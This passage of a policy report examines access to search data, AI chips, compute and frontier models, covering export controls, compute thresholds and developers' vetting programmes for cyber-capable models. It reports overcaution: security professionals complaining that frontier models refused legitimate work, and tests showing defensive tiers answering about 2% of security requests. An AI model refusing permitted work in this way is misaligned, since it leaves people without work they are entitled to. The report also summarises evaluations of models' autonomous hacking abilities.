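Google's right to object created a security problem, because Google might need to read an applicant's confidential plan for competing with it to assess whether the applicant is genuine. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Mehta rejected Google's request for its outside lawyers to see every plan automatically. Google may have access only if it believes in good faith that it needs the material to evaluate a recommendation, and the court can settle disputes.

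Google can also use its contractual rights immediately, notifying the committee at the same time, if it believes in good faith that a competitor has broken its agreement on search results. For advertisements, it must give the plaintiffs time to object before it acts, and then wait at least two weeks if they go to court. A competitor wrongly cut off from search results could lose users before anyone reviews the decision.

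### Two ways to vet recipients of search data

Europe imposes a parallel duty through Article 6(11) of the DMA, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on FRAND terms (PPC Land, *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*, 2026). On the same day as the Android decision, the European Commission announced in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that chatbots with search functions also qualify. Sharing begins in January 2027, at a price set by a formula. Before sharing, Google may assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks.

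| | Restricted Android features, EU | Search data, EU | Search data, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security test** | Google's published privacy, security and integrity conditions | Serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk | Approved security standards and no risk to national security |
| **Who applies it** | Google and certifiers it approves | Google | Justice Department and states, advised by a committee |
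| **Main danger of a wrong refusal** | Google protects Gemini | Google protects its search engine | Officials favour or punish a company for other reasons |

The American arrangement removes the commercial motive for refusing, because the government does not run a search engine. But officials can refuse on a ground that nobody outside the government can easily check. Under the European rules, Google can cite only technical and privacy risks, which outsiders can examine, but it makes the first decision and has the most to lose from sharing.

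### The appeal

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the data-sharing and syndication duties, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Google then asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse the ruling that it had broken antitrust law, in its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed on 22 May. If Google succeeds, the access duties and the vetting system built around them will end too.

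The Justice Department and the states have appealed too. They argue that Mehta made a legal error when he rejected a ban on Google's payments for default placement, according to MLex (2026), and want him to reconsider it. They want to move quickly because they fear that "a competitive window may close" while Google can still spend its monopoly profits. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026.

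The parties are still disputing the details before Judge Mehta. Google says the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The judgment lasts six years from February 2026, so each month of argument about how to share safely leaves competitors less time to use what Google shares.

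## Rules on who may buy chips and rent computing power

Google can share its search data with a rival and still have the data, but a chip can serve only one customer at a time, so any duty to share compute needs a rule about who goes without. Setting a fair price does not provide that rule. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 chips to rent, and customers want exactly 1,000 at $3 an hour. If a regulator decides that $2 is reasonable and customers want 1,500 at that price, the company has to turn away a third of the demand. It can turn away its competitors and still charge everyone it serves the same price. At $3 the company can serve everyone willing to pay, but the first customers to drop out are the small ones the duty was probably meant to help.

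A supplier can also refuse a rival by claiming a shortage that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute, so that the public can follow the pace of AI development. A regulator could use the same figures to check a supplier's claim that it had no chips to spare.

### First refusal for American buyers

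The nearest thing to a mandated queue for AI chips is U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from three Republican and three Democratic senators. It would attach a condition to the licences that companies need to sell advanced data-centre chips to "countries of concern". According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, these are about two dozen countries, including China. An applicant for a licence would have to certify four things:

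1. It announced the sale publicly and gave American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. It then gave preference to any who took real steps to complete a purchase within another 15.
2. It has no backlog of American orders for those chips, or for similar ones that rely on much the same production capacity.
3. It cannot reasonably foresee that the export will cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American customers, in the next 12 months.
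4. It does not offer foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

The Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence if the certificate were missing. The bill sets no number, although American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* describes the requirement as a domestic quota. The second condition could be much stricter than a quota. Under the bill's definition, a single documented American order that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times counts as a backlog. While chips are scarce, one such order could block every sale of that chip to China.

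The bill would do less for a small American company than its name suggests. A start-up would come ahead of a Chinese buyer but not ahead of Amazon, because the bill expressly forbids officials to choose between American buyers. The seller would still choose among them, and could favour companies it has invested in. The start-up would also have to pay the going price, since the bill only stops the seller from giving foreigners a better one. The bill has no security exception for dangerous American customers because it judges safety by nationality.

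Large cloud companies had more to gain from the bill, which would let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centres in most foreign countries without a licence. To qualify, a company would need strong security, annual audits and at least half of its computing capacity in the United States. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, while Nvidia lobbied against it.

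Brookings argues that the certification requirement could weaken America's lead in AI by undermining the global market for American chips. A Chinese buyer who might lose an order to any American with three weeks' notice has good reason to buy from Huawei instead. However, this objection is weakest during a shortage, when the bill would matter most, because Nvidia can then sell the same chips at home and lose little revenue.

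The Senate included a version in the annual defence bill it passed on 9 October 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final act that December. The separate bill went to the Senate banking committee on 6 November and had moved no further by June 2026, according to Congress Docket's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

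### Computing time paid for by the public

Governments can also buy compute and give it away, without forcing private suppliers to serve anyone. The European Union's AI Factories are publicly funded supercomputers with support staff, and the EU had selected 19 sites by October 2025. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Government laboratories supply some of its computing time, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donate the rest.

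| | GAIN AI Act | EU AI Factories | US research resource (pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is eligible** | Any American buyer | Users in the EU and associated countries | US-based researchers and teachers, and small companies with federal grants |
| **Who comes first** | Americans ahead of buyers in countries of concern | Start-ups and smaller companies | The best proposals that fit the programme's aims |
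| **Who chooses among eligible users** | The chip seller | The programme, with expert review of large requests | Reviewers |
| **What the user pays** | The market price | Usually nothing | Nothing |

The European programme sorts requests into queues by size. Beginners can get small allotments on a first-come, first-served basis. Requests for up to 50,000 chip-hours get a quick technical check, and outside experts evaluate larger ones. This is sensible, because fully reviewing every small request would take more resources than a wrong approval would waste.

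These programmes do not give anyone frontier-scale compute. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 1,400 times the limit for the quick European check. A university can use public compute to study a model, but a company that wants to compete with the leading developers still has to deal with commercial suppliers.

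Public provision also has security rules, but they are easier to apply because reviewers see a named applicant and a described project before granting any computing time, and the operator can stop the work. The applicant's competitors do not make the decision. The drawback is that officials and reviewers choose which research deserves support, and they may turn down unusual projects.

### Country tiers

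Most restrictions on compute concern exports. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers:

- **The United States and 18 allies**, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- **Most other countries** faced caps. The White House put the basic allowance at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country. Approved data-centre operators could get more, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count.
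- **About two dozen countries**, including China and Russia, stayed under a near-total ban.

The caps addressed a real problem, since smugglers were moving chips to China through third countries and Chinese companies were renting chips in those countries. But a national cap restricts honest buyers as well as smugglers. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the capped tier, including NATO members Poland and Portugal. Goods move freely within the EU, so a cap on Poland could do little while Germany had none. The caps would have been hard to defend against the OECD secretariat's question of whether a restriction is broader than necessary.

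The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. According to the American Action Forum, the administration was concerned that the restrictions could hinder American innovation and leadership. Individual deals replaced the tiers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The Emirates had promised to invest in American data centres.

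Under published caps, a country at least knew what it could buy. With a negotiated licence, the quantity can depend on what the buyer offers in return, and outsiders have trouble telling whether the security conditions or the investment secured the approval.

### Licences in return for a share of revenue

This problem is most acute in sales to China. American export rules rate a chip partly by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400, but gave it fast memory, which is valuable for running trained models. The GAIN AI Act would have closed this gap by also covering chips with high memory bandwidth.

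In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. President Trump said that he had first asked for 20%.

The payment does not reduce the danger. If an H20 costs $12,000, the Treasury receives $1,800 and the Chinese buyer receives the same chip as before. In the earlier model, *p* and *H* do not change, but the government gains a fee to weigh against them. A charge could serve security if officials set it equal to the expected harm, like a pollution tax, so that only sales worth more than that harm went ahead. Nobody published an estimate of the harm, and the negotiation of the rate from 20% down to 15% suggests that there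 was none.

Officials did have a security argument for selling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would get only weaker chips and that its developers would come to depend on American technology. This may be right, although the sales also help Chinese companies train and run better models. But the 15% revenue share was not a security measure, because it discourages sales, which is counterproductive if they improve American security, and does not repair the harm if they damage it.

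The original ban may still have been sincere, since the Biden administration wrote most of the chip controls and a different administration sold the exemptions. But foreign buyers have learned that a refusal on security grounds may be negotiable, which makes the next refusal less credible even when the danger is real.

China responded with its own security claim. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". Chinese authorities then discouraged domestic companies from buying American chips, a policy that also helped Huawei.

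In December 2025 Trump extended the arrangement to the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing score, in return for a 25% share. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule added stricter conditions. A seller must show that American customers have enough supply and that Chinese orders will not take manufacturing capacity from them. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must check its own remote users.

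The first two conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had just dropped. The limit on quantity and the checks on users could reduce the danger, and they would work equally well without the payment. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 statute forbids fees for export licences, so the tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15% deal had.

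Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from the administration. Their *AI OVERWATCH Act* would oblige the Commerce Department to require a licence for exporting certain chips.

### Renting a chip without moving it

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in Malaysia. American export law mostly covers the movement of goods, software and technology across borders, and a customer who sends data to a data centre abroad moves none of the controlled items. The GAIN AI Act had the same gap, because its exemption for trusted companies depended on who owned and controlled the chips, not on who rented them.

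The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote use of chips. Without such a law, the Commerce Department has to rely on narrower powers. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would use the chips to train AI models for China's military or for weapons of mass destruction.

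Renting out computing power can also be safer than selling chips, because a cloud provider can close a customer's account the same day, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped. A complete ban on renting to Chinese customers would push them towards smuggled or Chinese chips, whose use American officials could not monitor. These arguments hold only if the provider knows who its customers are.

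In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two presidential orders behind the proposal, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

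A customer could evade these checks by using a shell company, or by dividing its work among several providers so that none of them saw a suspicious amount. A national register of large customers would reveal some of this evasion. A duty to find out what a customer is training would also give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a legal reason to ask about rivals' plans, because they rent compute to companies that build competing models. Judge Mehta faced the same problem when Google wanted to read its competitors' applications for search data. A rule could require providers to separate their compliance staff from their AI business, or to send the sensitive details only to the government.

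### Testing the 10^26 threshold

The Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the 18 allies. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The rule did not restrict selling access through an API.

Regulators like thresholds based on training operations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But a count of operations predicts ability only while training methods stay the same. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.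 Outside estimates had typically been too high.

Most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the three leading developers, would therefore have fallen outside the control on weights. The company could have sent copies of them to a data centre in a capped country without a licence for the weights, though its customers there might still have struggled to get chips.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon come from clusters too small to monitor. The post added that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. He also guessed that new methods had multiplied the value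 of each operation by about three. On that guess, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 10^26, and another gain of the same size would bring it to about 3 × 10^25.

The obvious correction is a lower threshold. In November 2026, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, objected to a proposed federal safety cutoff of 10^25, which EconoTimes described as about 100 times below leading models. He said it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories.

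That comparison, from EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), assumes that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the year's Claude models exceeded the cutoff by less than a factor of ten, so 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested.

His concern about costs is still reasonable. Under the same assumptions, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A company that spends that much on one training run can handle some paperwork, but perhaps not a long safety review before every release. A lower threshold would be easier to defend if it required only a report, and stricter duties applied to models that then scored high on tests of dangerous abilities.

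Kaplan's post mainly discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability. Customs officers and cloud providers also cannot observe a model's loss, so they would have to trust the developer.

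The evidence mainly weakens the case for using one number to decide which finished models are dangerous. Chip controls can still be useful. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips for thousands of experiments and for serving customers, as well as for the final training run. A country short of chips can train a strong model but struggle to run a million copies of it.

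### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 40 technologies to control, 23 of them in AI (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26. Comments closed on 15 November. In the meantime, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership, even if the deal had already begun.

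According to Rong (2026), in *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, a large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The third condition would cover an efficiently trained model that the first one misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the size limit but ranks in the top ten. However, a developer cannot know its model's rank in advance, and the rank can change when a competitor releases a model. Officials would also have to choose which ranking to use.

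Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so the controls would not cover DeepSeek's published model or the open-weight versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Rong expects ERNIE 5.0, a closed model above the size limit, to need a licence. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue* for the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson said that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API or app would not. The Diffusion Rule drew nearly the same lines, as both governments saw the danger in possession of a closed model's weights and did not restrict paid access.

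The spokesperson's main justification was that terrorists or other malicious groups might obtain tools for attacking sensitive systems. This supports the proposed ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code, but it is a poor justification for the controls on general models. The draft offers near-automatic licences for open-source releases, even though publishing a model's weights makes them available to every malicious group. A closed model licensed to one foreign company faces stricter review, although it is much less likely to reach an attacker.

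The controls make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. A company that has already published its model has little left to protect. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who name both national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies as purposes. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. The new registration rule covers this kind of change of ownership.

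The ministry says the list is routine and targets no country. But it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, for projects such as training and shared technology. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society's policy institute, who sees the draft as a sign that the trade truce with the United States is fragile and warns that Washington may retaliate. If China later eases these controls in exchange for looser American chip controls, access seekers in both countries will have reason to doubt that either government had been weighing the danger.

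## AI developers' own decisions to refuse or restrict model access

Until mid-2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use their models. They could turn a company away by enforcing a contract term or by declining to sell. The first prominent refusals had openly commercial reasons, and security became the main reason later, when models became good at hacking.

### Windsurf and Cursor

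Windsurf made an AI coding assistant that ran partly on Anthropic's Claude models. In spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for its Claude 3.x models, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. He worried that other companies would suffer too.

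Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because, in co-founder Jared Kaplan's words, it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). Kaplan also said that computing capacity was limited and that Anthropic wanted to focus on lasting partnerships.

A shortage explains why Anthropic had to limit some customer's access, but not why it chose Windsurf. Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, which compete with Windsurf, seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 at its launch, according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf had no direct access, although its users could still reach one of the new models through their own Anthropic accounts. Anthropic had also launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, that February, so it stood to gain if users left Windsurf.

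OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which had led Anthropic to cut Windsurf's supply of models, then fell through. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounts that Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and that Cognition, the maker of Devin, took over what remained. The facts resemble *Aspen Skiing*, in which a firm ended a voluntary arrangement with a smaller competitor. But Windsurf would have struggled to prove that Anthropic had a monopoly, since it could buy models from Google or OpenAI.

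OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not provide future models (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its next model, Astra.

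A record of broken promises is better evidence than a general warning, and such a record also counted against China Telecom. But Cursor's new sister companies committed the breaches, and OpenAI praised Cursor itself after nearly four years of working together. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX in both models and coding tools. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, so it had much less to lose than Windsurf.

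Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, although a competitor now owned it. The market research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have done so partly because it values the SpaceX computing power it uses. This is an analyst's inference, and Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as keeping a large customer. If IDC is right, a rival with something to trade can keep access that a start-up like Windsurf would lose.

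### Contract terms against competing products

In August 2025 it emerged that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its commercial terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Those terms prohibit reverse engineering and using Claude to "build a competing product or service", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes Wired.

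OpenAI replied that it had used its access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar.

Both accounts can be true, because the same comparison can reveal a safety flaw and show a competitor which scores it has to beat. Anthropic's exception treats the two purposes differently, but Anthropic would have to judge which one OpenAI was pursuing.

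Like Anthropic, OpenAI has such terms, which it described as similar to xAI's. Developers have a legitimate reason to stop customers from distilling their models, but a ban on competing products covers much more than distillation. A developer that sells a coding tool, a security scanner and a general assistant competes with many of the companies that build on its models. A narrower term could forbid training on a model's outputs and leave customers free to build rival applications. A ban on competing products would hardly work in patent licensing, because a phone maker that takes a FRAND licence often competes with the patent's owner.

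### Refusing customers because of their owners

Anthropic's terms already barred use of its services in China and some other places, but companies based there kept getting access through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation that companies in those places own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that laws in countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

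Anthropic also feared that these companies could help rival militaries or use distillation to speed up their own AI development. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion closely resembles the FCC's argument against Chinese carriers. But the FCC also relied on China Telecom's conduct, whereas Anthropic's rule depends on ownership alone, so an excluded company cannot qualify by behaving well. The rule excludes a hotel chain with a Chinese parent, while a surveillance company with 49% Chinese ownership passes the ownership test. A clear percentage has the advantage of leaving Anthropic little room to favour one applicant over another.

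The commercial evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave up paying customers, which a company using security as a pretext would be reluctant to do, but some of those customers build competing models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

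### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it announced eleven outside partners for its defensive programme, Project Glasswing. Six were large technology companies (Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom), and three sold networking or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Besanson's calculation counted only these launch partners, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

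Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The announcement invited maintainers of open-source software to apply but gave other organisations no application process or selection criteria. Many of those organisations lobbied Anthropic privately over the next two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

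On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet its security requirements.

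In terms of the earlier model, Anthropic chose its partners mainly for the size of the benefit, *B*, and used the security requirements to keep the probability of an incident, *p*, low. This makes sense if access could leak from each additional partner. It also puts a trustworthy hospital serving one city far below a software company whose code runs in thousands of hospitals.

### The evidence that Mythos was dangerous

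Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic described some flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, so outsiders could check those examples. For many others it published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it show later that it had known the details.

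Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

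The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on ordinary computer systems, not on the industrial equipment the test was about. In May a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

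An independent body tested the product, published the results and stated their limits. This is much better support than AT&T had for its protective box, or than the Defense Department had for keeping AT&T intact.

The tests do not show how much the restriction reduced the danger, which is the OECD secretariat's second question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon also "substantially exceeded" the institute's forecasts of hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Holding Mythos back could therefore only give defenders a head start. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic said that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Organisations outside the programme got some benefit when partners repaired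 shared software, but they could not use the model to search their own.

Anthropic's reason for the restriction also changed quickly. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, a public version of the next Mythos model that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was probably close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote the first statement, and it deliberately set them to block some legitimate work. Still, a regulator that had relied on that statement to approve the restriction for a year would have approved it for far too long.

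### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI gave more people access but limited what each could do. It started Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks in February 2026 and added tiers with stricter verification in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Users in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer sensitive requests.

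In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines the models with security tools and a network of partners. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. All three were also in Glasswing, so a smaller security company in neither programme faced competitors that were in both.

Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It does not say how it weighs these factors, and the last favours large organisations. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to the most specialised model. Approved users may not extend their access to customers, although security vendors can apply separately to become Daybreak partners.

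In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced work, including attacks. Red tier members could use the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both tiers require identity checks, continuous monitoring and binding agreements, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. In one test, the standard model answered 1.5% of security requests, the Blue version about 2%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The test probably contained many requests that the Blue tier is meant to refuse, but a defender who needs to make such requests would still gain almost nothing from joining that tier.

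### Complaints from those left out

Many security professionals complained that frontier models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Others could not pass the identity checks for access. An applicant with a Korean identity card wrote in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that the system had blocked further attempts and that support staff had said they could neither override the result nor share the criteria. A researcher in another thread reported passing Anthropic's check instantly but failing OpenAI's, and suspected a software bug. These are individual accounts, but if nobody can correct a faulty check's result, the person refused has the same problem as someone refused on purpose.

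*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, makes the broader criticism. It accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access but objects that developers set them ad hoc, and asks who decides them, by what published criteria and with what recourse. It adds that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received.

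The US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Amodei in support of smaller organisations. He said that limiting Glasswing to about forty companies had left out many others, and objected to contract terms that kept partners from warning them about urgent risks. Anthropic then let its partners share findings with outsiders, including community and regional banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Gottheimer asked OpenAI to do the same. A bank can repair a flaw without having the model that found it, so this change reduced the harm of exclusion with little added risk, provided that the warnings reached only defenders.

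Foreign complaints were as much about dependence as about danger. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access to Mythos, while OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British finance minister, said that laboratories like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Members of the European Parliament demanded equal terms. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, defended Anthropic's caution, suggesting that the company wanted proven testers and fewer chances of a leak. In June Anthropic reportedly gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

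British banks waited longer for access to Mythos. In July only a few banks in the country had it, mainly the British operations of American lenders, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Anthropic replied that it had begun supplying the newer Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating with the American government, which by then restricted who could use the model.

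### Published criteria

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this private selection with an expanded application scheme, and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work allowed** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised attack tests and writing attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure |
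| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Main evidence** | Identity and a description of the work | Accreditation or other proof of security work | Authority to test such systems, and a need the middle tier cannot meet |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part |

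A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify for the middle tier if it is at least a year old, advertises its services, has two certified testers and supplies a recent report or reference. These requirements address much of RUSI's complaint about criteria but do less about recourse. An applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no independent appeal and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

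Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A company needs separate approval for each product or service it wants to sell to customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Restricting vendors has a sound purpose, because an attacker could pose as a customer. A regulator could borrow the FCC's rule for telephone exchanges and check whether Claude Security meets the same conditions as its competitors' products.

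### Antitrust and the access programmes

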